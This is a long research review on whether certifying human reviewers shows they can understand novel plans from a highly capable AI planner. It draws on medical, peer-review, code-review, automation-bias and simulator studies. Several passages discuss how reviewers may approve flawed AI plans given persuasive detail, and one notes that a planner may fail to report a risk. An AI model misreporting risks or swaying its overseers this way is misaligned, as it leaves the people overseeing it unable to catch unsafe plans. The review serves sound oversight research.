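The evidence for a large C comes mostly from medicine. In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University asked doctors and medical students to think aloud while examining standardised patients, who present the same illness to everyone. The classic account is *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). The researchers found a general method, which was to form a few hypotheses within minutes and then gather evidence for and against them. But *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that students used the same method, and the experts just had better hypotheses. Success on one problem also poorly predicted success on another, with typical correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

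The formula gives a correlation of P/(P + C) between two single cases, so the worked example falls in the middle of that range. Some later figures are lower. *Multiple tutorial-based assessments* covers nearly 400 medical students in each of two years. Stable differences between students made up 10% of the variation in first-year marks and 8% in the second year. How a student did in a particular course unit, relative to that student's usual level, accounted for 36% and 28%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.1 between two marks for the same student in different units and clinical domains. The comparison is rough because a course unit is broader than a case.

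Researchers disagree about what C consists of, and how well a certificate predicts ability on a new case depends heavily on the answer. If C were only inconsistent marking and ambiguous questions, each candidate's real ability would be the same on every case, and the score in the example would correlate 0.89 with real ability on the new case. If half of C were such noise, the correlation would be 0.52. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether case specificity is partly an artefact of this noise. They point out that repeated measurements of a person's thumb with a ruler give nearly the same length each time, whereas a station in a clinical examination measures something vaguer with a cruder instrument.

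Inconsistent marking probably isn't the whole explanation. Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996) studied a 1992 examination in which examiners agreed acceptably well, yet candidates' morning results generalised poorly to the afternoon, with coefficients of 0.30 to 0.47. Sorting the scores into pass, borderline and fail made the examination even less reliable. A certificate records only the pass, so it contains less information than the score.

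However, a larger study, *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006), analysed three Medical Council of Canada examinations, which 6,342 graduating students took. Each examination had about 35 written cases, each with questions on the key decisions. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions on the same case rather than between cases, so a student who answered one question about a patient correctly might well miss the next one about the same patient.

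This finding gives little support for relying on certificates, because stable differences between students were still the smallest source of variance. It also matters for plan-specific tests, because one good answer about a plan is weak evidence that the reviewer would answer the next question about it correctly. Norman and colleagues recommend two or three questions per case for examinations that cover many cases. A test on a single plan would need more because it has no other cases to average over.

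### When experience makes judgement trustworthy

Examination statistics show that performance varies, but they don't show when an experienced person's judgement deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and others with good intuitions, expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and enough practice, with clear and rapid feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse may notice that a baby is developing an infection before a blood test detects it, because there are early signs and she has seen many sick babies. Nobody learns to forecast politics decades ahead, however long they try, because there are no reliable cues to learn.

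A grid meets the requirement for regularity because its physics is stable. Whether the engineer has had enough practice depends on the plan. She may have relieved the same overload fifty times and seen the result within minutes, but she has no such history with a switching sequence that an AI system has just devised. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. Fires are generally regular enough to learn about, but those firefighters had not had the chance to learn about a fire under those conditions.

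Reviewers also get poor feedback on their decisions. A reviewer who refuses a plan rarely finds out whether it would have worked, and one who approves a flawed plan may see it succeed by luck. Ten years of approving plans could make a reviewer more confident without making her any better at spotting bad ones.

Her confidence would not reveal the problem. Kahneman and Klein found no inner sign by which people can tell a skilled intuition from a guess that feels right. They also think most professionals have "fractionated" expertise, meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A certificate in auditing covers both accounts receivable and signs of fraud, but auditors may judge the first well and the second much less well.

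### Adaptive expertise

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) offers the best reason to expect competence to carry over to unfamiliar plans. It distinguishes routine experts, who are fast and accurate as long as the materials and tools stay the same, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their procedures work. That understanding lets adaptive experts predict what will happen in unfamiliar conditions and invent new procedures. For example, a farmer who has learned about plants as well as farming routines can probably cope with unusual weather or a new disease.

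Hatano's studies of the abacus show how narrow routine expertise can be. The best operators, who picture an abacus in their heads, could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was ordinary. Schoolchildren who took abacus lessons became quicker and more accurate at written arithmetic, but they understood the principle of carrying and borrowing no better than before. An examiner who measured only speed and accuracy would have rated both groups highly and learned nothing about how they would handle a new kind of problem.

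Medicine offers some evidence that deeper knowledge helps with hard cases. Norman reports that expert doctors seldom mention basic science in everyday diagnosis because they don't need it. But when researchers gave kidney specialists very difficult cases, the specialists drew on far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful. This suggests that an engineer who knows why power flows as it does can reason from that knowledge when a plan matches nothing in her experience. The cases were still kidney cases, however, so they are better evidence that such knowledge helps with new combinations of known parts than that it helps with a control scheme based on principles she doesn't know.

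Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people are more likely to become adaptive experts when their materials vary naturally, when they can experiment with little at stake, and when those around them value understanding over speed. They call these ideas speculation, with little evidence behind them. If they are right, a control room is a poor place to become an adaptive expert, because the equipment is standardised and a mistake can cut off a city. A simulator that lets trainees try things that don't work would be better.

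A certifying body could test for adaptive expertise directly by asking candidates to explain why a procedure works, tell suitable variations from unsuitable ones, and modify the procedure when the constraints change, which Hatano and Inagaki treat as signs of understanding. The examination would still sample only the candidates' understanding of the procedures it covers. How far that understanding extends beyond those procedures would remain an empirical question.

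### What a pass on one plan adds

Even when a certificate cannot settle whether a reviewer understands a particular plan, it is useful because it affects how much we can conclude from a test on that plan. Doctors face the same problem when they interpret a laboratory test. Elstein and Schwarz (2002) explain in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* that the probability of a disease after a test depends on both its probability beforehand and the strength of the new evidence.

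In an invented example, 90% of reviewers who understand the plan pass a test specific to it, and 20% of those who don't understand it also pass. Reviewers who understand the plan are therefore 4.5 times as likely to pass as those who don't. The starting probabilities in the table are also invented.

| Reviewer and plan | Chance of understanding before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
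| Certified, familiar plan | 90% | 98% | 53% |
| Certified, novel plan | 40% | 75% | 8% |
| Uncertified, novel plan | 5% | 19% | Under 1% |

A pass from an uncertified reviewer is weak evidence that she understands the plan, because so few uncertified reviewers do. Of 1,000 such reviewers, 50 understand the plan and 45 of those pass the test, along with 190 of the 950 who don't understand it. For a pass to make it 95% likely that an uncertified reviewer understands the plan, the test would have to pass no more than about one in 400 of those who don't. For certified reviewers facing a novel plan, one in 32 would be enough. Certification therefore makes a realistic test accurate enough to use, and the test provides evidence about understanding of a novel plan that certification alone cannot.

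The example assumes that certified and uncertified people are equally likely to pass without understanding the plan. That probably overstates the test's accuracy, because an engineer who knows the vocabulary and the usual reasons for switching operations can give plausible answers about a plan she has barely read. The examiner needs questions that she can't answer from general knowledge, such as why this plan reverses the usual order of two steps.

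The prospect of a test may also make people read less well. Inagaki and Hatano asked Japanese college students to translate a letter from English and told some of them that someone would evaluate the result. Those students looked up more words and took longer, but they did less to bring out implied meanings. A reviewer who expects questions on a plan might likewise memorise its steps and give less thought to what it leaves out. One experiment on translation doesn't establish that, but it is a good reason not to tell reviewers exactly what form the questions will take.

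### Certifying people to handle the unfamiliar

Someone who favours certification alone could reply that the examination should instead test whether reviewers can analyse an unfamiliar plan and will refuse what they cannot follow. Reviewers with that skill would not need prior experience of every plan, and an organisation could certify the skill once.

The analysis half of this proposal has a discouraging history. Medical educators spent years looking for a general problem-solving ability that they could teach and test separately from knowledge of particular diseases. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, Christine McGuire called it a "chimera" in 1985 and complained that studies kept reporting the same negative result. *Clinical Reasoning*, an article on teaching and assessing the subject, largely agrees and adds that performance is inconsistent even across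 problems with the same diagnosis. Elstein came to think that inconsistency across cases, known as case specificity, showed the limits of teaching a general strategy. AI plans are unlikely to be an exception, although some licensed crews have coped with simulated emergencies unlike those they trained for.

Certifying that reviewers will refuse plans they don't understand is more promising than certifying that they will understand every plan, because they only have to notice when they don't understand. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist making judgements outside their competence. Their professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Financial analysts and psychotherapists get weaker feedback and are more prone to overconfidence, and reviewers of AI plans will often be more like the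 analysts.

An examiner could test refusal by including some plans with a gap that nobody could fill from the information supplied, and failing candidates who approve them. This would improve any certificate. But the ability to notice a gap may be as case-specific as everything else the examination tests, and candidates who know that some plans are defective will look harder than they would in ordinary work. Also, if certified reviewers understand 40% of novel plans and refuse the rest, the organisation loses most of what it wanted from the planner.

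### Relying on the certificate inside a boundary

A more modest proposal is to accept certificate-only approval within a defined repertoire and test reviewers on everything else. Airlines already do something similar, since a type rating is enough for most airports but not for the special ones. The invented figures also support this approach. In 100 reviews of familiar plans by certified people, 17 reviewers would fail the test, though nine of them would have understood the plan. In 100 reviews of novel plans, 52 would fail, and only four of them would have understood. A failed test is therefore much more likely to indicate a real lack of understanding when the plan is novel.

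The proposal only works if someone can tell which plans are novel. The reviewer is an obvious candidate, and Klein considers the ability to recognise an anomaly a mark of real expertise. Some doctors sense that a case fits no familiar category and deliberately search for the diagnosis. But Klein and Kahneman also conclude that professionals and those who observe them both struggle to tell where the professional's skill ends. The skyscraper fire, for instance, may have looked like other fires, and the important difference was in the condition of the structure.

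The planner may be able to detect that it has used an unusual method, but it may lack information about what the reviewer has learned. If it misjudges a risk, it may also fail to report it. A sensible rule would add a test when the planner gives a warning, but would never remove one because the planner gave reassurance.

Software could compare each plan with a record of the plans that reviewers have trained on. This would catch visible differences, such as a substation that has never been split before, but it would miss a familiar sequence of switches that is safe only under an unusual assumption about tomorrow's wind. Exact matches would be rare, so someone also has to set a rule for which differences matter, as regulators do for variants of an aircraft.

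None of these detectors is reliable. Mistaking a novel plan for a familiar one is worse than the reverse, because a reviewer may then approve the plan without understanding it, whereas the reverse only adds an unnecessary test. The organisation should therefore define "familiar" narrowly and test reviewers whenever it is in doubt. It could also test them on a random sample of the plans it has classed as familiar. In the invented example, certified reviewers pass 83% of tests on familiar plans and 48% on novel ones. If the pass rate in the sample fell below 83%, some novel plans might have been misclassified as familiar.

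### Spreading the cost of certification

Certification is also cheaper per plan, because an organisation pays to train and examine a reviewer once and can spread the cost over thousands of plans, while it has to pay for a plan-specific test every time. Most of the money for plan-specific tests would go on writing questions, because each plan needs its own and a test that reviewers have already seen is useless.

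This comparison is slightly misleading, because both arrangements use certified reviewers. Dropping the test saves only the cost of the test, which the organisation should weigh against the harm the test prevents. Suppose one plan in 100 is unsafe, approving an unsafe plan causes $1 million of harm on average, and the test cuts the share of unsafe plans that reviewers approve from 30% to 15%. Each test then prevents 0.01 × 0.15 × $1 million, or $1,500, of expected harm. If the average harm is only $20,000, the figure falls to $30, which would hardly pay for the time a reviewer spends answering. The test also adds costs when it wrongly holds up sound plans.

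The economic argument justifies letting certified reviewers approve plans that can do little damage, however novel, without testing their understanding of each one. The argument is weakest for rare and dangerous plans, where a day of an expert's time is small compared with the possible harm. It also depends on an estimate of how much harm a plan could do, and for a truly novel plan that estimate may be as uncertain as everything else about it.

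### Who knows the right answers

The main difficulty with plan-specific tests is marking them. A reactor examiner has a scenario guide to mark against, but if an AI planner is better at the work than every human, there may be nobody who can write an equivalent guide to its plans. An examiner who takes the answers from the planner is testing whether the reviewer agrees with it.

People may still be able to check a plan when they are worse than the planner at finding one. Kahneman and Klein note that Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find alone, but those grandmasters could recognise that an idea was sound once someone led them through it. Similarly, a planner that searches a trillion switch settings may find one that no engineer would have thought of, but an engineer can still check it against the limits of each line.

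The chess example is less reassuring than it looks, because the weaker players accepted good ideas, and a reviewer also has to reject bad ones that come with a persuasive explanation. People often skip even an easy check. Many intelligent people who hear that a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, answer that the ball costs ten cents. A few seconds of addition would show that it doesn't, yet about half the students at top American universities get it wrong. People also judge an event more probable when its description is more detailed, as Elstein and Schwarz describe, and an AI system can supply any amount of detail.

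Simulation can supply some of the answers, as it does in reactor examinations. The examiner alters the plan in ten ways, such as swapping two steps or making a switch fail, and runs each version through the grid software. He asks the reviewer whether each version would overload a line. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a reviewer who guesses will pass about 5% of the time, and one who has a 90% chance of getting each question right will pass 93% of the time. A certified reviewer who passed a test like this on a novel plan would have about a 92% chance of understanding it, compared with 75% in the earlier example. But someone who can get 70% of the answers from general knowledge will pass 38% of the time, so the examiner has to choose alterations whose effects are hard to guess.

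An organisation with a simulator good enough to mark the test should also use it to check the plan directly. The reviewer is there for whatever the simulator leaves out, such as a maintenance crew working on one of the lines or a forecast she has reason to distrust. The examiner cannot mark questions about those things by simulation, but he can ask her which assumptions the simulated result depends on and how she would check them. Someone who knows the grid could judge her answers without being able to produce the plan.

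If a plan has reversible early steps, the organisation can check the reviewer's predictions against real results, including predictions that a simulator can't test. The reviewer predicts the result of each step before it happens, and the organisation can stop when her predictions fail. This works for a switching sequence with pauses, but not for a plan whose harm appears only at the end or years later.

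Outcomes can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made many of his predictions come true. A reviewer could build an equally impressive record if most approved plans turn out well and no one learns how the refused ones would have gone. Outcomes over hundreds of plans are better suited to evaluating the certification test, by showing whether reviewers who pass it approve fewer plans that later go wrong.

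Certifying bodies also have trouble establishing the right answers, but less so, because they can build examinations from old cases that experts have had years to explain. A novel plan has no such history, and if it relies on principles that only the planner understands, there may be nobody competent to examine reviewers on it. An organisation could test such a principle on a small scale until some people understand it well enough to question others. Until then, it has no good way to find out whether a reviewer who approves the full plan understands it.

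## Studies of qualified reviewers looking for errors

Most research on case specificity compares one examination result with another. An employer cares more about criterion validity, which is whether people with better scores do better work. There is now good evidence that hospital doctors with better scores do better work, but the evidence is less encouraging for people who look for errors in other people's work.

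### Examination scores and patients' deaths

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies US specialists in adult medicine, who take its exam soon after their hospital training. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) linked the scores of 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who care for patients on hospital wards) to 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. The patients had Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and had a median age of 79. The researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and compared doctors within the same hospital, so the result does not simply reflect high scorers getting jobs at better hospitals.

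Overall, 3.5% of the patients died within seven days of admission. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die in that time than those whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter (95% interval 3.1% to 13.0%), and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. These are relative reductions, so 8% of 3.5% is about one death fewer in every 360 admissions. By 30 days, the relative reduction in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, and readmissions were not associated with scores.

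Defenders of certification can fairly point out that one death in 360 is a lot across a health system. They can also point out that supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of their training, including ratings of medical knowledge, predicted none of the outcomes. An organisation that lets managers decide who is ready to review AI plans therefore has a reason to use an examination instead.

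The top quarter also requested 2.4% more specialist consultations. Perhaps they were better at recognising when they needed help, which would be valuable in a reviewer facing a novel plan. They may equally have noticed more conditions that needed a specialist.

The study did not assign patients to doctors at random, and ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) discloses that the lead author works for the board that sets the examination. The study also compared high scores with low ones, whereas a certificate records only a pass. A later study of more than 4,000 hospitalists, which ABIM also publicised, found the same 8% difference in seven-day deaths using a continuing test of knowledge, which makes a chance result less likely. However, it counted deaths in the two years before the doctors took the test, so it does not show that scores predict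 later deaths.

Each doctor in the 2024 study accounted for 66 hospital stays on average, presumably most of them for illnesses that hospitalists see often. The result is therefore about average performance on familiar illnesses, which is what the formula for predicting one new case suggests a score would reflect. It doesn't show how well a high scorer would treat one patient with an unfamiliar illness.

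### Choosing journal reviewers by their credentials

Treating patients also differs from reviewing someone else's work. The largest body of evidence on reviewing comes from scientific journals, which ask researchers to read a manuscript, look for flaws and recommend whether to publish it. Like an AI plan, each manuscript is new and written to be convincing. No state licenses these reviewers, but editors can look up their degrees, positions and training, which serve much the same purpose as a certificate.

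In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) tested whether reviewers' credentials predict good reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They surveyed 306 experienced reviewers about their academic rank, statistics degrees, grants, committee work and training in critical appraisal (the methodical assessment of research). These reviewers wrote 2,856 reviews over four years, and editors rated each one from 1 to 5.

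The researchers then built a statistical model to separate acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones using only the reviewers' credentials. They measured its success by the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen acceptable review higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. A perfect model would reach 1, and a coin toss would reach 0.5. This model reached 0.52, and a second model, meant to separate excellent reviews from satisfactory ones, reached 0.53.

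A few credentials did correlate with better reviews. Reviewers who worked at a university hospital had 85% higher odds of writing an acceptable review, and those with experience of judging grant applications had 89% higher odds. Academic rank and training in critical appraisal made no detectable difference. Members of research ethics boards wrote worse reviews, for reasons nobody could explain.

The 0.52 is surprisingly low given those odds. If about half the reviews came from university hospitals, ranking by that fact alone should put about 57 pairs in 100 in the right order, counting ties as half. The published figure may therefore understate how useful credentials are. But an editor who chose correctly 57 times in 100 would still do little better than chance.

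The more serious objection is that everyone in the study was already qualified. The journal stops using reviewers who regularly score 1 or 2, and only 7% of the reviews scored that low. Comparing licensed pilots with one another would not show whether the licence matters, because it would leave out people who cannot fly. Similarly, Callaham and Tercier's result shows that further credentials are of little help in choosing between reviewers who have met a basic standard, but not that a journal could recruit unqualified reviewers. This is still a problem for AI plans, since an organisation would need to know which of its certified reviewers it could rely on for a given plan.

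The outcome measure is also imperfect. Editors rated how useful each review was without a list of the manuscript's flaws to check it against, so a fluent review that missed a fatal error could have scored well. If the ratings are partly noise, no credential could predict them closely, even one that accurately predicted a reviewer's ability to find errors.

Earlier studies were smaller, and one looks much more favourable. Callaham and Tercier describe a 1993 study by Evans and colleagues in which reviewers had an 87% chance of producing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the manuscript. Reviewers with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. But the last two are not really qualifications, since the editor also rated the reviews and hiding the authors' names is part of the review process. At the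 *BMJ*, a general medical journal, youth and training in statistics or epidemiology were the only useful predictors of review quality, and together they explained 2% of the variation.

### Planted errors

Researchers can plant errors themselves instead of relying on editors' opinions. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports such a trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three published papers, and sent every reviewer all three over the course of the study. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper.

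Reviewers differed a good deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to spot any given error, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore better than others at finding errors in this paper, or tried harder.

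The average probably understates what reviewers could find. A reviewer in another *BMJ* test, which had eight planted errors, described their review in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look further if they wanted more. That review would have scored poorly on a count of errors found, even though it reached the right verdict for good reasons.

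Verdicts in the 607-reviewer trial were better than the error counts suggest. After the training period, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the test paper. Two or three serious errors are usually enough to justify rejecting a paper, and they may be enough to justify rejecting a plan. Still, about a quarter of these qualified reviewers did not recommend rejecting a paper with nine major errors.

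Reviewers who did not reject a paper were also less likely to report biased randomisation, a fault in how patients were allocated to treatments and the error that reviewers detected most often. Fewer than 40% of them reported it, compared with over 60% of those who rejected. Combined with the 76% figure, this means that about 24 of 100 untrained reviewers would fail to reject, and at least 14 of those 24 would not have reported the faulty randomisation. An editor who asked every reviewer how patients were allocated, and disregarded favourable reviews from those who could not answer, might have removed many of the bad recommendations.

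If asked about randomisation, some of the 14 might have answered correctly, and they might then have changed their verdict too. Either outcome would help the editor. But the editor would have to know to ask about randomisation, and the researchers knew only because they had planted the fault.

### Does training help?

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. The gains from training were small. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, summarises in plain language a 2023 review that pooled ten trials. It reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Cochrane has low certainty in this difference.

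Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Afterward, 92% of one trained group and 84% of the other did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. This was an improvement, because every paper in the trial deserved rejection. But the researchers included no sound papers, so they could not tell whether training had made reviewers better at telling sound papers from flawed ones or just harsher.

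A day's course on research methods may have been too general to help. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) tested training based on actual reviews. New reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* were paired with mentors from the best 5% of the journal's reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor reviewed the same manuscript and the two were supposed to discuss it. The 24 mentored reviewers did no better than 22 others who received only the standard written materials. Both groups averaged about 3.5 on the five-point scale, and their scores fell over time.

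Houry and colleagues seem to overstate their trial's precision when they argue that it makes a missed benefit unlikely. Their interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points worse to 0.6 points better. The standard deviation of average scores among the journal's established reviewers was only 0.7, so a benefit of 0.6 points would nearly move an average reviewer into the top sixth. The intervention was also light, since newcomers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over the three reviews.

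Cochrane concludes that training peer reviewers may lead to little or no improvement. The participants were already researchers and most of the training was brief, so the trials count against giving experienced professionals a short course on reviewing AI plans and then certifying them. The trials don't show that reactor operators gain nothing from 18 months of classes.

Houry and colleagues suspect that reviewers need prompt, detailed feedback to improve. Journals give little feedback, and it arrives long after the reviewer has finished thinking about the manuscript. Like Callaham and Tercier, Houry and colleagues conclude that journals should keep measuring each reviewer's performance, because journals cannot predict it well from credentials or reliably improve it. This supports checking reviewers' work but is not enough to justify testing every reviewer on every manuscript.

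### Code reviewers who miss security flaws

Software developers routinely review one another's code before it goes into a product. Here too, researchers can plant a flaw and know what a competent reviewer should find. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None found all seven. The researchers found that more experience does not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. Experience could still matter, because with 30 people a correlation of up to about 0.36 would not have been statistically significant.

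In that experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones. They may therefore have found more real ones partly because they were more willing to report problems, rather than because they were more skilled.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a code change of about 140 lines. The code handled employees' holidays and did not check what users typed. In one version, this allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the user types part of a database command and the program runs it. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money instead of paying it.

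The two flaws have the same cause, and the same kind of check fixes both, yet 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the textbook flaw and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the other. The researchers had not told reviewers to look for security problems, so both figures reflect what people notice unprompted. The reviewers of the two versions had similar backgrounds, so differing qualifications are unlikely to explain the gap. Many developers seem to have what Hatano and Inagaki call routine expertise, having learned to recognize the classic attack but not to ask, wherever a program accepts input, what would happen if the input were absurd.

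This is some of the most direct evidence available on how novelty affects qualified reviewers. To catch the holiday flaw, developers only had to recognize a principle they already knew in an unfamiliar place, yet detection fell by two thirds. However, two flaws are a small sample, and the negative number may have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

### Having a skill and applying it

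After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited them to look again. Of the 80 who had missed it, 20 now found it and 60 missed it again. Those 20 already had the knowledge they needed but had not used it in the first review.

Competence in a reviewer thus has two parts, and a certificate is evidence mainly of the first. The reviewer must have the skill, and she must apply it to the document in hand. The chance that she detects a flaw is

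P(detects) = P(has the skill) × P(applies it, given that she has it).

If the warning made everyone who had the skill apply it, then 86 of the 146 reviewers (59%) could find the flaw in their version. Of those 86, 66 found it without a warning, which is 77% of them and 45% of all reviewers. The real share with the skill is probably higher, because some people who could have found the flaw may not have bothered to look again. A few may also have succeeded just because they had more time.

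A second experiment by the same group removes the doubt about extra time. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to review code with no special instructions, with an instruction to focus on security, or with that instruction and one of two security checklists. It reports that the instruction alone made reviewers eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. This probably means eight times the odds, because Braz and colleagues' 2021 paper describes an odds ratio of 6.9 as "seven times more likely" when the detection rates, 65% and 21%, differ only about threefold. The effect is large on either reading. Neither checklist significantly improved detection further, even though one was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code.

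An examination strongly prompts candidates to look for errors, so the scores measure what they can do when they are already looking. In ordinary work, nobody tells a grid engineer that the day's plan has a flaw.

A plan-specific test would prompt reviewers who have the skill to use it, and would screen out those who lack it. An organisation could do some of the prompting much more easily with a simple instruction, such as "look for a way this plan could black out a city". But an instruction provides no evidence of whether reviewers followed it, and reviewers who read the same one every morning may stop noticing it.

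### Qualified clinicians with AI advice

People may also fail to apply a skill they have because an AI offers an answer before they have worked out their own. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to diagnose tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, from MRI scans of 200 ligaments. The clinicians did this both with and without AI assistance, in random order.

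The AI raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But 45.5% of the remaining errors were associated with automation bias, and clinicians at every level of expertise made such errors. In 200 diagnoses, the average clinician made about 26 errors alone and seven with the AI, about three of which were associated with automation bias. Removing the AI to prevent those three errors would result in about 19 more errors overall.

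The crossover design is useful because it shows what the same clinicians could do unaided. Lack of skill is a poor explanation when someone diagnoses a scan correctly alone but wrongly with bad advice, although people sometimes read the same scan differently on two occasions. The clinicians' accuracy also varied much less with the AI, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points compared with 13.1 without it. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since scores close to 100% have little room to vary, but it also suggests that the assisted results depended more on the AI than on who was using it. If so, a certificate that ranks people by their unaided skill would be a poor guide to how they perform with assistance.

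Experience may matter more when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed an AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

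| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups were less than three points apart in accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right, but almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. This is an argument for certification, because experience helped most when the AI made a mistake, which is when a reviewer is needed. It also means that managers would see almost no difference between their best and worst reviewers as long as the AI was right. Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This would happen less often in practice than in the experiment, since few hospitals would use a system that was wrong in 12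 cases out of 40.

Better explanations from the AI may not solve the problem. The Radiological Society of North America reported an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation. Local explanations mark the part of the image behind the AI's diagnosis, while global ones show similar earlier cases. When the AI's diagnosis was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Local explanations also led physicians to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right. Explanations attached to AI plans could likewise make it easier for reviewers to approve good plans without helping them reject bad ones.

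Wang and colleagues propose withholding the AI's diagnosis when its output falls in a range that tends to mislead people. They estimate that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated the figure from existing data and did not test the method on clinicians. The method carries over poorly to AI plans because the plan is the thing being reviewed, whereas a clinician can still read the scan without the AI's diagnosis. The nearest equivalent would be to show the engineer the forecast overload and have her write down what she would do, and what she would worry about, before she sees the planner's answer. If the plan is of a kind she could never have devised, her own answer would give her little to compare it with.

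## Simulator experiments with licensed crews in unfamiliar emergencies

Pilots and reactor operators train in simulators, which let researchers test the same people in familiar and unfamiliar emergencies. A licensed pilot can face the same engine failure twice, once as her airline's training presents it and once in a form she has never practised. If her licence were good evidence of competence in situations she hasn't practised, she should do about equally well both times.

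### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. They first presented emergencies the way training normally does, and all 18 pilots responded correctly to every one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances unlike the usual drill, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

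The emergencies were a stall, wind shear (an abrupt change in the wind) close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that pilots were slower to respond and less likely to carry out the procedure correctly when an event surprised them. Airlines train their pilots for all three events, so the pilots were nominally familiar with them.

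The pilots had just shown that they knew what to do. Geven attributes their difficulty to the drills, in which pilots never practise recognising an emergency in the various forms it can take. The perfect scores also illustrate a weakness of checks that use familiar drills. If everyone gets full marks, examiners cannot use the marks to tell who will struggle when the emergency looks different.

However, Casner's experiment varied more than familiarity. In the drill, the pilots knew what was coming, much as the code reviewers did once researchers had warned them of a vulnerability. In the other version, they had to notice the problem, identify it and act within seconds, possibly while startled. The review suggests startle may account for some of the decline. A grid engineer who has twenty minutes to read a switching plan at her desk is unlikely to be startled by it, so the pilots' results may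 overstate how much novelty alone would affect her.

*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses* (2025) treats urgency and familiarity as separate factors, although its participants were still learning to fly. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) used rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events to produce surprise, and sudden, loud or threatening ones to produce startle. The researchers included extra surprising events because they expected it to be hard to surprise enough pilots. Pilots in a simulator experiment expect something to go wrong, but a reviewer reading the fortieth plan of the day does not, so simulator results may overestimate how well reviewers would perform.

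### Reactor crews in textbook and complicated emergencies

Reactor emergencies unfold over minutes or hours, so they are closer to the engineer's situation. The largest experiment took place in a research simulator at Halden in Norway, where 14 operating crews went through two emergencies, each in a textbook and a complicated version. It tested *human reliability analysis* (HRA), the methods engineers use to estimate how likely operators are to fail at a particular task. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives the results.

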